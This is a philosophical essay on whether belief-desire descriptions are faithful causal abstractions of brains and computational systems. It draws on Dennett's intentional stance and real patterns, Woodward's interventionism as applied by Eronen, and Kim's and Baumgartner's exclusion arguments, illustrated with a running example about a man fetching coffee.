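# Beliefs and desires as causal abstractions of physical and computational systems

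## Two ways of describing one agent

People explain one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, but a neuroscientist can describe the same people as networks of firing neurons. Similarly, we can say that a chess program wants to save its queen, or that it executes a list of instructions on a chip. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) opens with the problem of how such descriptions fit together. Beckers and Halpern consider one model of human behaviour whose variables are beliefs, desires and intentions, and another whose variables are neurons. They ask whether the first model is a faithful abstraction of the second, and what that question should mean.

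Roughly, an abstraction leaves out detail, and it is faithful if the missing detail makes no difference to what causes what. Beckers and Halpern give a simple example of an abstraction that can fail this test. It replaces three low-level variables, X, Y and Z, with their sum, which is harmless as long as only the sum affects what happens next. But if the settings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) lead to different outcomes, the sum doesn't determine the outcome, because it is 1 in both cases. A belief may well be something like a sum over many neurons, in which case describing an agent by its beliefs could fail in the same way.

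The answer matters partly because people so often explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, hold that social cognition depends on explaining behaviour by mental states, and they built a computer model that infers from a person's movements what that person believes, wants and can see. Such explanations sound causal (she ran because she thought the shop was closing). If they are causal, something about how the brain works should support them.

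People also care about many things in other people's minds. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI system could learn human values, starts from the fact that people want others to be happy, not merely to look happy. Nobody observes another person's happiness directly, so people care about something they can only infer. The essay also considers a person who values the happiness of ghosts. There are no ghosts, so nothing in the physical world corresponds to their happiness and nobody can affect it. Other people's beliefs and feelings presumably do correspond to something in the physical world, but it would be good to be able to explain why.

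### Three stances toward Jim

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. He introduced them in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with a chess-playing computer, but they also apply to people. In an example from the philosopher Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, a man called Jim tells Jane that he is going to get a cup of coffee, and there is a fresh pot in the kitchen. The task is to predict where Jim will go.

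Jane could take the physical stance. She would find out what Jim's body is made of, down to the particles if necessary, and what forces act on it, then calculate his movements from the laws of physics. This should always work in principle, but in practice the calculation would take too long to be useful.

She could instead take the design stance and predict Jim from the functions of his parts, assuming they work properly. People predict when an alarm clock will ring in this way, by looking at where the alarm hand points, without knowing or caring whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett extends the stance to hearts and kidneys, so Jane can predict that Jim's heart will keep pumping as he stands up, but not which room he is heading for.

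In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described how to predict an agent's behavior using the intentional stance. Suppose Jane wants to predict what Jim will do. She treats him as a rational agent and works out what he ought to believe, given where he is and what he has had a chance to learn, and what he ought to want. Then she predicts that he will act to further his goals in light of his beliefs. If Jim wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen, she predicts that he will go to the kitchen.

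These predictions are coarse. Jane cannot say which foot Jim will lead with or which mug he will take. Dennett counts this as a strength, because a prediction that does not depend on such details can support further predictions, such as that there will soon be less coffee left for Jane. The stance also has limits. In Dennett's example, if someone pumps the alarm clock full of liquid helium, only physics will predict what it does. And if Jim faints in the corridor, Jane can no longer predict what he will do from his desire for coffee, and has to consider his blood pressure instead.

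### Causal models and interventions

To ask Beckers and Halpern's question about Jim, we have to write the belief-desire description as a causal model. A causal model consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each, and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. If a variable depends on nothing else in the model, its equation just sets it to a fixed value.

An intervention sets a variable to a value, overriding the variable's usual equation. For example, an equation might give the rent of a flat in terms of local wages and the number of flats. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) describes government rent control as replacing the equation for the rent X with X = r, where r is the controlled rent. The other equations stay the same, so an economist can still use them to work out, say, how much money tenants have left at the end of the month.

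Jim needs three variables:

- B is 1 if Jim believes there is coffee in the kitchen, and 0 if he does not.
- D is 1 if Jim wants coffee, and 0 if he does not.
- A is 1 if Jim goes to the kitchen, and 0 if he does not.

The equation for the action is

A = B AND D,

which makes A equal to 1 when B and D are both 1, and 0 otherwise. As things stand, B = 1 and D = 1, so A = 1 AND 1 = 1, and Jim goes. Now set B to 0. The old equation for B goes and B = 0 replaces it. D is still 1, and the equation for A is the same as before, so A = 0 AND 1 = 0. Jim still wants coffee but he does not go to the kitchen. In life, Jane might bring this about by telling him that someone has finished the pot. (If she adds that it tasted of washing-up liquid, she has probably changed D as well, which is a different intervention.)

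Suppose Jim normally forms the belief by looking, so that B = S, where S is 1 if he has seen a full pot. If S is 1, setting B to 0 leaves S at 1, because changing Jim's mind now does not change what he saw earlier. Similarly, if Jane locks the kitchen door, she sets A to 0, but Jim's belief and desire do not change. If she instead only notices that Jim has stayed in his chair, she should conclude that he lacks the belief or the desire, since by the equation nothing else would keep him there. Intervening on a variable can therefore support different conclusions from observing it, even when the value is the same.

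Going to the kitchen requires B AND D, so to bring someone there who neither wants coffee nor believes there is any, Jane has to change both. To stop someone who was about to go, she need only change one. Wu, Schulz and Saxe used this asymmetry in *How to Change a Mind* to study how people think about other minds. They report that both adults and children use the causal structure behind it when they try to change what someone else will do.

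The model is crude. Eronen points out that if Jim believes the coffee is finished, he will probably go straight to the cafeteria, and A = 0 covers both that and staying in his chair. An action variable with the values kitchen, cafeteria and neither would distinguish the two. Jim could also be too lazy to get up, which the model has no variable for.

Computer hardware fits the same notation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write a small logic circuit with four inputs as a causal model. One gate compares the first two inputs and gives 1 if they match, another does the same for the last two, and a final gate compares the two results. If all four inputs are 0, every gate gives 1. If one of the first two gates is then held at 0, the final gate gives 0, although no input has changed. Jane performed the same operation on Jim's belief.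 Since one can write both the circuit and the state of mind as variables and equations, it at least makes sense to ask whether one such model abstracts another.

### How beliefs depend on brains

Supervenience is one of two standard terms philosophers use for the way a high-level description depends on a low-level one. A high-level state supervenes on a low-level state if the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original. That arrangement supervenes on the molecules, because nobody can alter it without moving some pigment. Being a genuine El Greco does not supervene on them, since the copy has the same molecules and is a fake. If Jim's belief supervenes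 on his brain, he cannot stop believing that there is coffee in the kitchen unless something in his brain changes.

Multiple realisation occurs when relevantly different physical states or structures count as the same high-level state. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on the mushroom bodies, a very different structure, in bees. How common such cases are is disputed. Polger describes a famous experiment in which researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex. The animals could apparently still see, which seems to show that a different kind of tissue can realise vision. Sceptics answer that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had grown some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so perhaps the realiser was not so different.

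The coffee model requires only that more than one state of Jim's own brain counts as B = 1, which is hard to doubt given how many neurons he has. It doesn't require a memory common to humans and bees. Supervenience guarantees that each complete brain state corresponds to a single value of B, while multiple realisation allows many brain states to correspond to the same value. The map from brain states to beliefs is therefore many-to-one.

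Supervenience still falls well short of abstraction. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, stresses that a supervenience thesis doesn't explain why the dependence holds. A circle's area and its radius supervene on each other, but they cannot each be the reason for the other. Supervenience also ties Jim's belief to his brain only at one moment, so it is compatible with any account of where he goes next.

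### Prediction, causation and abstraction

Three claims about Jim are easy to confuse: that the belief-desire description predicts what he does, that his beliefs cause what he does, and that the coffee model is a causal abstraction of a model of his brain.

The claim about prediction is the easiest to establish. In 1971 Dennett claimed only this much about the chess computer. His definition left open whether the machine really has beliefs, and he thought the calculation would be the same whether one called them beliefs or something more guarded. (He later proposed that a pattern in behaviour is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of the data.) *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical account of treating a system as if it were an agent, likewise treats the stance as optional, and accepts that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.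 If several sets of beliefs and desires predict Jim equally well, the predictions alone cannot show which of them, if any, matches what goes on inside him.

Something can also predict Jim's behaviour without causing it. When Jim announces that he is going to get coffee, he nearly always goes, so the announcement predicts his behaviour well. But if someone asks him to read the same sentence aloud from a card, he will stay where he is. To show that his belief is a cause, one has to change it while holding his desire fixed, and find that his action changes. People clearly assume that changing a belief in this way would change the action. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that people use their understanding of minds to plan how to change what others think and do, in teaching for example, and that such planning requires a causal model, not just a statistical one. This is evidence about what people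 assume, and the assumption could be wrong.

In practice the two claims tend to merge, because a good predictor has to cope with changed circumstances. To predict Jim well, Jane must also be able to say where he would go if he thought the pot was empty. Eronen quotes a 1991 footnote in which Dennett went further, claiming that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has thereby discovered a causal power. The card suggests that this step needs an argument.

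The claim about abstraction is the most demanding because the coffee model and the brain model must agree on the result of every relevant intervention, including those nobody ever carries out. Geiger and colleagues say the two models must agree on hypothetical statements as well as factual ones. If we intervene on the neurons and then translate the result into beliefs and actions, we must get the same answer as if we translate first and then intervene on the beliefs.

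That claim could fail while the other two hold. Imagine that Jim can learn about the coffee by seeing the pot or by hearing about it from Jane. Seeing leaves his brain in state n1, hearing leaves it in state n2, and both count as B = 1. Because of a quirk in his wiring, n1 sends him to the kitchen when he wants coffee, but n2 does not. As long as Jim nearly always sees the pot for himself, Jane's predictions keep coming true. Supervenience holds too. The belief also counts as a cause in Eronen's sense, which requires only that some intervention on it would change the action, as taking Jim from n1 to a state of not believing does. But if his brain were put into n2 while he wanted coffee, the coffee model would give A = 1 while Jim stayed in his chair, which is the same problem as with the sum of X, Y and Z.

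One repair is to map n2 to B = 0, on the grounds that a state that never moves Jim toward the coffee was never the belief. The equation for A then holds. But this repair works less well if Jim, in n2, still tells visitors that there is coffee in the kitchen, because the belief was supposed to explain that too. The other repair is to split B into two variables, one for coffee he has seen and one for coffee he has heard about. The larger model might be a good abstraction of Jim's brain, but neither new variable would be the belief that there is coffee in the kitchen.

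## Real patterns in behaviour

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looks for a middle position on whether beliefs exist. Philosophers have mostly assumed that either science will find beliefs in the head or people will have to stop believing in them. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A stone's centre of gravity is a point that physicists define to make their calculations easier, not a part they could find by cutting the stone open. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is defined just as precisely but is useless. If we are more willing to call the centre of gravity real, it must be because it helps us describe the world.

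His argument that beliefs are like the first point goes roughly as follows:

1. People predict one another well by ascribing beliefs and desires.
2. Nobody can predict pure randomness, so behaviour must contain some pattern that these predictions exploit.
3. A pattern is really there in some data if some description of the data is shorter than listing them item by item.
4. A description of people in terms of beliefs and desires is enormously shorter than one in terms of atoms, and still gets most predictions right.
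5. So beliefs and desires are part of the description of a real pattern, and they are as real as that pattern is.

Dennett claims only that this view of beliefs is quite possibly right, because the same view is clearly right about some simpler cases, the simplest of which consists of dots.

### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which made five black squares. It also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random, more in some frames than in others. The squares are obvious in the cleanest frame, and nobody can see them in the noisiest.

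Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. You could send the colour of each dot in turn, using one bit per dot. This takes 900 bits and works for any frame. Or you could send the rule (ten black, ten white, repeat) and a list of the dots that break it. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. If nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits and the rule a few more. The total is far below 900, so the squares are a real pattern.

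Dennett also counts the squares as real at 25% noise, where about 225 of the 900 dots are wrong. Listing these exceptions at 10 bits each would take 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to send every dot. But there are about 2^725 ways to choose 225 dots out of 900, so a number about 725 bits long can identify all the exceptions, leaving plenty of room for the rule. At 50% noise, the same method needs about 895 bits, and the 5 or so bits it saves are not enough to state the rule. That frame therefore has no pattern of squares, even though the same program printed it.

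Six frames could be sent by name, "A" to "F", using three bits each. But this only works if the receiver already has copies of those six, and a general system has to handle any frame. There are 2^900 possible frames, so giving each one its own name requires names up to 900 bits long, as many bits as it takes to send the dots themselves.

On Dennett's definition, a pattern exists in data if there is a shorter description of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People would probably see no pattern in the dots of a noisy frame written as a string of hexadecimal digits, but the pattern would still be there. The number of bits needed to describe the frame does not depend on the eyes and interests that affect what people notice.

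Often we don't need an exact copy. We can say "five black squares, 25% noise" and leave out the exceptions. This description is very short but wrong about a quarter of the dots. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot. One uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while the other has found some order in the errors and works much harder for each bet. Both make money. Which method is better depends on how much a mistake costs and how much time there is to calculate, and Dennett thinks the same trade-off explains why people use the intentional stance.

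### Gliders and chess players

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, as an intermediate case between dots and people. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. At every tick, the number of a cell's eight neighbours that are on determines what happens to it. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. These rules are this world's only laws of physics, and anyone who applies them to every cell can predict its future perfectly.

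A glider is an arrangement of five "on" cells that reappears one cell down and one to the right after four ticks. To work out cell by cell where it will be after 400 ticks, you would have to update at least 25 cells 400 times, which makes 10,000 small calculations. If you know about gliders, you can divide 400 by 4 and conclude that it will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right. This answer assumes that nothing gets in the way. Another arrangement, the eater, destroys a glider in four ticks, and stray debris can break either of them. So rules about gliders usually hold but have exceptions, even though the rule for cells has none.

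Enough gliders and eaters can in principle form a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any computer program. Streams of gliders can serve as its tape. Dennett cites William Poundstone's calculation that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would take about 10^13 cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be about 3 kilometres across, and anyone far enough back to see all of it would see only a glow.

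An observer who knows what the glow is can take the design stance, ignore the gliders, and track the symbols on the tape and the state of the machine. This again saves a great deal of work. It also adds a risk, because debris may drift in and break the machine during a computation, and the observer could not predict this from the symbolic description.

Finally, suppose the machine is running a chess program that plays against itself. If the observer knows which glider streams stand for which moves, she can take the intentional stance and predict White's next move by working out the best one. Dennett contrasts this with updating a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, which takes roughly 10^18 updates. The intentional prediction can fail because the program may play badly. Even for a good player it is imprecise, as Dennett reckons that the intentional stance usually rules out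 only about 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. Whenever a prediction from the chess position disagrees with one from the cells, the one from the cells is correct.

The example is a fairly easy case for the intentional stance, because someone designed this machine to play chess and made sure that glider streams standing for the same move have the same effect on the game. Nobody did this for Jim's brain, where states n1 and n2 both counted as believing that there was coffee but sent him to different places.

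### Five views of the pattern

Dennett compares his view, which he calls mild realism, with those of four other philosophers. They disagree about what the success of belief-desire prediction shows:

- Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain, written in a language of thought.
- Donald Davidson holds that beliefs are real, and that equally good interpretations of a person differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius.
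- Dennett holds that beliefs are real because the pattern predicts so well, but that two equally good interpretations can disagree about what someone will do, with no deeper fact to decide between them.
- Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who use it.
- Paul Churchland holds that there are no beliefs, and expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will stop using this one.

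Dennett replies to Rorty that astrologers see patterns too, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them. He replies to Churchland that an account in terms of neurons would surely make fewer errors, but few people will want to switch to it if it is nearly as long as the full list of data. This is a good reason to keep talking about beliefs, but it seems a weaker reason to think that Churchland is wrong about what exists, because a description can be useful without matching anything in the brain.

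Dennett responds to Fodor with another set of frames. He scattered black dots around five centres, so that the edges were blurred. He then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random on the frame and gave all the dots in it the colour that most of them had. The result looks much like the black squares, though no step used a rule about ten black dots and ten white ones. In the same way, a brain could produce behaviour that fits a tidy set of beliefs without containing anything so tidy.

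This works well against Fodor, but it causes a problem when we consider interventions. Suppose someone changes a single dot halfway through making a frame. In the original process, no other dot changes, because each dot depends only on the rule and its own noise. In the process with the slit, the changed dot may alter the next vote and so change its neighbours. The two frames can look alike, and even compress equally well, although the processes that made them respond differently to the same intervention.

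### Footnote 22

In footnote 22, which Eronen quotes, Dennett says that beliefs do have causal power, correcting some readers of a draft who thought he was denying it. He adds that the usual methods of manipulating variables can test for this power. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because it more reliably makes New Yorkers believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the lettering will matter less than changing what the sign means.

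The example is convincing because the restaurant can change the sign and count the customers. But the footnote makes a stronger claim, that whoever finds the predictive pattern has "ipso facto" found the causal power. Jim's announcement about coffee was already a counterexample to this, and with a barometer we can also count the bits.

Let P be 1 if the air pressure drops, R be 1 if the barometer reads low, and S be 1 if there is a storm. Pressure drives both of the others, so

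R = P and S = P.

If a log covers 1,000 days, with storms on about half of them in no particular order, listing the storms takes about 1,000 bits. Someone who already has the barometer readings can replace the list with one sentence saying that storms occurred on exactly the days when the reading was low. This is a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, and you could make money by betting on it. But pushing the needle down to "low" on a fine day would not produce a storm. It replaces R = P with R = 1, while the equation for the storm is still S = P, and P is 0.

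As *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* points out, a formula may predict Y from X equally well whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third variable causes both.

Dennett might reply that he meant only patterns that survive because they are good design. The footnote is attached to a passage about such patterns, including sensible rules of thought that evolution would tend to find. But this reply may not help, because instrument makers also keep the barometers that predict storms and throw away the others.

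A better reply is that the log was too short. If it had included days when somebody pushed the needle, the rule would have failed on those days and the pattern would have looked worse, but only slightly. If people tampered with the needle on five of the thousand days, the rule would gain at most five exceptions, at about 10 bits each, and would still compress the log very well. Rare interventions hardly affect how well a description compresses the data, but a causal model has to predict their effects correctly even if they never happen.

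*Patterns, Information, and Causation* (Andersen, 2017) treats causes and effects as real patterns, each with its own tolerance for noise, within a network of causal processes that it takes as given. This allows patterns like beliefs to be causes. It does not justify the inference in the footnote, because the causation comes from the network rather than from the compression.

A pattern that fits past behaviour may also fail in new conditions. Dennett describes a frame as a window onto a much larger world of data, and the 900 dots in a frame don't guarantee that the next dot will follow the rule. Suppose Jane has watched Jim walk to the kitchen every morning for years. She says that he wants coffee, while a colleague says that he wants to get away from his desk. Both have predicted every trip so far, but if the office puts a coffee machine on Jim's desk, their predictions will differ and at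 least one of them will be wrong.

Jane could reasonably insist that a good belief-desire account must also work in conditions nobody has seen yet, but she cannot tell from past success alone which account will. She needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how Jim's brain works or of how people in general have behaved after similar changes. This matters a lot for AI systems, since the most worrying predictions about them concern situations they have never been in.

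### Fluids, gases and leftover noise

In 2026 Millhouse, Petersen and Ross published *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, a collection that applies the idea to subjects from physics to economics. Millhouse explains in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett had planned to reply to every chapter but died before he could. Some chapters discuss what a pattern needs besides a short description to count as real.

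In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) explains what makes a pattern real in terms of structure. He considers a small sealed box of fluid containing about 10^24 atoms. A full description takes six numbers for each atom, three for its position and three for its velocity. Fluid dynamics describes the same box with a few smooth functions for quantities such as density, pressure and temperature. Wallace says that there really is a fluid in the box, and that it is a pattern in what the atoms do. But he notes that a physicist who uses the pattern and calls it real does exactly the same work as one who uses it and calls it a fiction, so calling it real needs further justification.

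Wallace finds this in the mathematics. Under suitable assumptions, physicists can derive the equations for fluids from the equations for atoms. Some combinations of the atomic variables change in a way that depends, approximately, only on one another, so one can ignore everything else about the atoms. This condition is much stronger than compression, and the sum of X, Y and Z did not meet it.

Wallace then applies this to beliefs, with some hesitation, and concludes that they exist in the same sense as fluids do. He adds that the success of the intentional stance needs an explanation in terms of brain mechanisms. Physicists have carried out large parts of the derivation for fluids, but Wallace sees only suggestive fragments of a reduction of thought to physics. The comparison therefore shows what it would take for beliefs to be as well founded as fluids, but leaves open whether they are.

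Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, stresses that real patterns exist only at certain scales. Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume, holds only approximately, and only if the volume changes slowly. A handful of particles in an enormous container do not amount to a gas. Beliefs presumably exist only at certain scales too. It makes sense to ask what Jim believes this morning, but not much sense to ask what he believes during a particular millisecond.

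Ladyman also thinks that the Game of Life is a misleading example. Its gliders show up in only one kind of data, the cells, while scientists usually want to detect a thing in several independent ways. Some physicists accepted atoms only after very different methods had produced the same count of them. For Jim's belief, two independent sources of evidence would be where he walks and what he tells visitors, and these disagreed in brain state n2. Scientific patterns also lose information. The gas laws replace about 10^23 quantities with three, and nobody can recover the original quantities from those three. A scientist who uses the laws no longer has the list of exceptions and has to decide how much error to accept.

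According to McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, nobody can draw that line without being arbitrary. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and whatever is left over:

E(x) = A(x) + R(x),

where E is the data, A the pattern and R the remainder, or noise. Take the numbers 3, 5, 4. They contain the pattern 1, 2, 3 with remainder 2, 3, 1, and they equally contain 9, 0, 9 with remainder −6, 5, −5. Scientists make good use of this freedom. In measurements of sea level, oceanographers find a flattened sphere, which they explain by the Earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys, due to uneven gravity, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. Someone studying either pattern can treat the other as noise.

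McAllister rejects both prediction and compression as tests of which patterns are real. He says that a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them, with more noise. Against compression, he supposes that something in the world causes a pattern P, while nothing causes another pattern, Q. An experimenter could rearrange all the other influences on the data until Q compressed them better than P did. The test would then favour Q, even though the cause of P was acting as before. He concludes that there is no way to separate real patterns from the rest, and that we should count them all as real.

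This damages Dennett's view less than it seems to, because his criterion only requires a pattern to give a description shorter than the full list, not to beat rival patterns. Most arbitrary patterns, like 9, 0, 9, fail that test. Still, McAllister is right that enough noise from other sources can make a pattern fail it even when the pattern's cause is unchanged. How well a description compresses someone's behaviour therefore depends partly on what else is happening around them.

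His thought experiment also suggests a different test. If the experimenter removed the cause of P, P's contribution to the data would disappear, but Q has no cause to remove. McAllister would object that every pattern has some cause, since the world produces all of the data. But the cause of an arbitrary pattern in the sea-level measurements might be a jumble of winds, tides and gravity that nobody could alter without altering much else. A belief should be easier to alter separately. For example, Jane can change Jim's belief that there is coffee left by telling him it is finished, without changing his desire for it.

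## Whether beliefs and desires are causes

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that don't push or pull on anything. If beliefs are like that, Jim's belief about the coffee helps Jane predict where he will go, but only his neurons cause him to go there. Eronen notes that several philosophers have rejected the intentional stance for this reason, and that Dennett accepted that beliefs don't cause behaviour in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, before he took a different position in footnote 22.

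This is awkward for Dennett because he also wants beliefs to be real. If having the belief makes no difference to anything Jim does, it is hard to see why we should think the belief exists. Everyday explanations would also be false. We say the woman ran because she thought the shop was closing, but if beliefs cause nothing, she ran because of her neurons and her thought had nothing to do with it.

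### Woodward's definition

Eronen replies with a theory of causation called interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed. Its central idea is that a cause is something one could in principle use to control its effect. Woodward's definition is relative to a set of variables:

X is a cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or Y's probability distribution, while every other variable in the set that is not on a path from X to Y stays fixed.

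An intervention on X with respect to Y has to meet four conditions:

- It causes the change in X.
- Nothing else contributes to that change.
- It does not affect Y except through X.
- It is not correlated with any cause of Y that lies off the path from X to Y.

Eronen illustrates this with a trial of penicillin. If the nurse who gives the drug also cleans the wound, patients may recover because of the cleaning, which breaks the third condition. If doctors give the drug only to their healthiest patients, that breaks the fourth. Placebos and random assignment can prevent such problems.

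The definition puts few limits on what a cause can be made of. Woodward's examples include a newspaper's editorial policy, which can change how people vote, and a freeze in Florida, which can raise the price of oranges. The policy can be a cause even though nobody expects to find it in the editor's brain. Eronen concludes that a belief can be a cause without being a structure that a neuroscientist could find in the brain. He keeps what he likes about Dennett's view but drops the claim that beliefs are abstract.

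Eronen argues that we are justified in treating beliefs and desires as real causes if they predict a great deal of behaviour, are robust, and satisfy Woodward's conditions. Something is robust if people can detect or measure it in several independent ways. Eronen's example is the North Atlantic Oscillation, a fluctuation in the difference between the low air pressure near Iceland and the high pressure near the Azores. Its relationship to individual air molecules is extremely complicated, but it shows up in many independent measurements and climate models.

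The third requirement matters most, because a barometer reading can be both predictive and robust without causing the storm. Eronen also uses the requirements to exclude thermostats. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it believes the room is cold, but he thinks we have no clear idea of how to intervene on that belief. He finds chess computers harder, and suggests that their beliefs are at best slightly robust, since there are unlikely to be many independent ways to detect them. That may have been reasonable for chess computers, but it depends on the tools available for looking inside a machine, which can improve.

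### Changing what a witness believes

Eronen cites the misinformation experiments of the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues to show that scientists already intervene on beliefs. In his example, people watch a video in which a pickpocket in a black hat steals a wallet. After a delay, the experimenters tell the viewers that the hat was red. When asked about the theft, the viewers report a red hat.

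In Woodward's terms, the misleading information is the intervention, the belief about the hat is X, and the witness's answer is Y. The experimenters don't know which neurons they are changing. They choose what to say by considering what it will make the witness believe, so they are taking the intentional stance.

Suppose an experimenter randomly chooses which witnesses to tell about a red hat. In a large enough experiment, the two groups should be about equally attentive and honest, so a clear difference in their answers must be due to the misinformation. But this doesn't show that the misinformation worked by changing the witnesses' beliefs about the hat. A witness who remembers a black hat might say "red" because the experimenter seems to know better, or to be polite. The misinformation would then have affected the answer without changing the belief, which Woodward's third condition forbids.

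As Eronen describes it, the experiment measures only what people say, so it cannot distinguish a changed belief from a polite answer. Offering money for the right answer would help, as would having the witness pick out the thief from photographs of men in different hats. If these methods agreed, that would also be evidence that the belief is robust. Even then, the experimenters might have changed other beliefs too, such as the witness's confidence in her memory.

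### The exclusion argument

A perfect version of the experiment would still leave a deeper problem. Anything that changes a belief also changes the brain, and the brain seems able to account for the person's behaviour without any help. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Following the summary that Baumgartner gives in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009), it applies to Jim as follows:

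1. Jim's walk to the kitchen has a sufficient physical cause, which is a state of his brain.
2. His belief that there is coffee supervenes on that brain state, but is not identical or reducible to it.
3. The brain state and the belief do not both cause the walk, since ordinary actions do not have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the belief does not cause the walk.

Some events have two sufficient causes, for example when two stones hit a window at the same moment. But each stone reaches the window by its own path, while the belief can get someone to the kitchen only through the brain. Kim asks what entitles the belief to a "free ride" on the brain's causal chain.

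Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. Kim said that his argument relied on a perfectly intuitive understanding of causation, but *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* describes three experiments in which ordinary people were willing to count both a high-level property and its realisers as causes. This makes the appeal to intuition look weak, though it doesn't show that ordinary people are right.

List and Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, argue that if causes are things that make a difference, it is a contingent matter whether a physical cause excludes a high-level one. Suppose Jim believes that there is coffee and goes to the kitchen, and his brain state n1 realises that belief. If his brain had not been in n1, it would have been in n3, which also realises the belief and would also have sent him to the kitchen. Being in n1 rather than n3 then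 made no difference to where he went, but having the belief did. If n3 would have left him in his chair, however, the exact brain state did make a difference. Whether the exact brain state makes a difference therefore depends on whether the states that realise the belief all lead to the same behaviour.

Baumgartner has his own version of the argument, which turns Woodward's definition against the people who hoped it would help:

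1. Some state of Jim's brain is a cause of his walk.
2. His belief supervenes on that brain state without being reducible to it. This is not a causal relation, so the brain state is not a step on a causal path from the belief to the walk.
3. The belief causes the walk only if there could be an intervention on the belief with respect to the walk.
4. Such an intervention must be independent of every cause of the walk that is off the path from the belief to the walk, and the brain state is such a cause.
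5. Nothing can change the belief independently of the brain state, because the belief supervenes on it.
6. So there could be no such intervention, and the belief does not cause the walk.

This version needs weaker premises than Kim's. It does not require the brain state to be a sufficient cause, and it does not assume that actions rarely have two causes. Woodward's theory allows an effect to have two causes. In one of Baumgartner's examples, a neuron makes two others fire, and either of these is enough to make a fourth fire. Both count as causes of the fourth's firing because an experimenter could keep one silent while switching the other on and off. She could not do this with a belief and the brain state it supervenes on.

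The argument also applies to editorial policies, the weather and anything else that supervenes on smaller things without being reducible to them. If the argument is sound, none of these can cause what their parts cause. Most people would rather give up the definition than accept this. Even Baumgartner says in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013) that something seems wrong with a theory that excludes such causes on purely conceptual grounds.

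### What to hold fixed

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replied that the standard exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about how to treat variables that supervene on others. Lawrence Shapiro defends a similar view, and an example about rain shows why it is plausible. If a botanist wants to know whether a plant grows better with more than 70 millimetres of rain a month, it would be silly to insist that she bring the rainfall below 70 millimetres while holding the exact amount at 85.

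The revised definition therefore allows some variables off the path from X to Y to change. X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while the other variables off that path stay fixed, except for those related non-causally, such as by supervenience or definition, to X, to Y or to a variable on the path. The fourth condition on interventions gets a matching exception. With these exceptions, Jane can intervene on Jim's belief and let his neurons change with it.

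Baumgartner answers that the revised definition makes mental causation true by stipulation. Suppose a belief supervenes on a single brain variable, and that variable causes an action. Any change to the belief changes the brain variable, which can change the action, so the definition counts the belief as a cause of the action. By the same reasoning, the belief automatically counts as a cause of whatever the brain variable causes. Someone who thinks the belief causes nothing expects the same experimental results, so no experiment could settle the matter.

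Eronen responds that real beliefs supervene on a great many variables, and that this makes the question empirical again. For example, suppose Jim believes there is coffee (B = 1) when at least two of three neurons fire. He wants coffee, so he goes to the kitchen exactly when B = 1. Of the eight possible firing patterns, four count as believing and four as not believing. There are therefore 16 ways to switch the belief on, one for each pair of starting and final patterns, and all 16 send him to the kitchen.

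Suppose that Jim's eyelid twitches whenever neuron 1 fires. Of the 16 ways to switch on the belief, nine start the twitch, one stops it and six leave it unchanged. So the belief has no stable effect on his eyelid, though it does have one on where he goes. Switching on neuron 1 is a less reliable way to move Jim than switching on the belief, because it sends him to the kitchen only if exactly one of the other two neurons is firing, which is true in two cases out of four. We could only learn this by studying how the neurons work, and in a brain with different wiring the belief might have had no stable effects at all.

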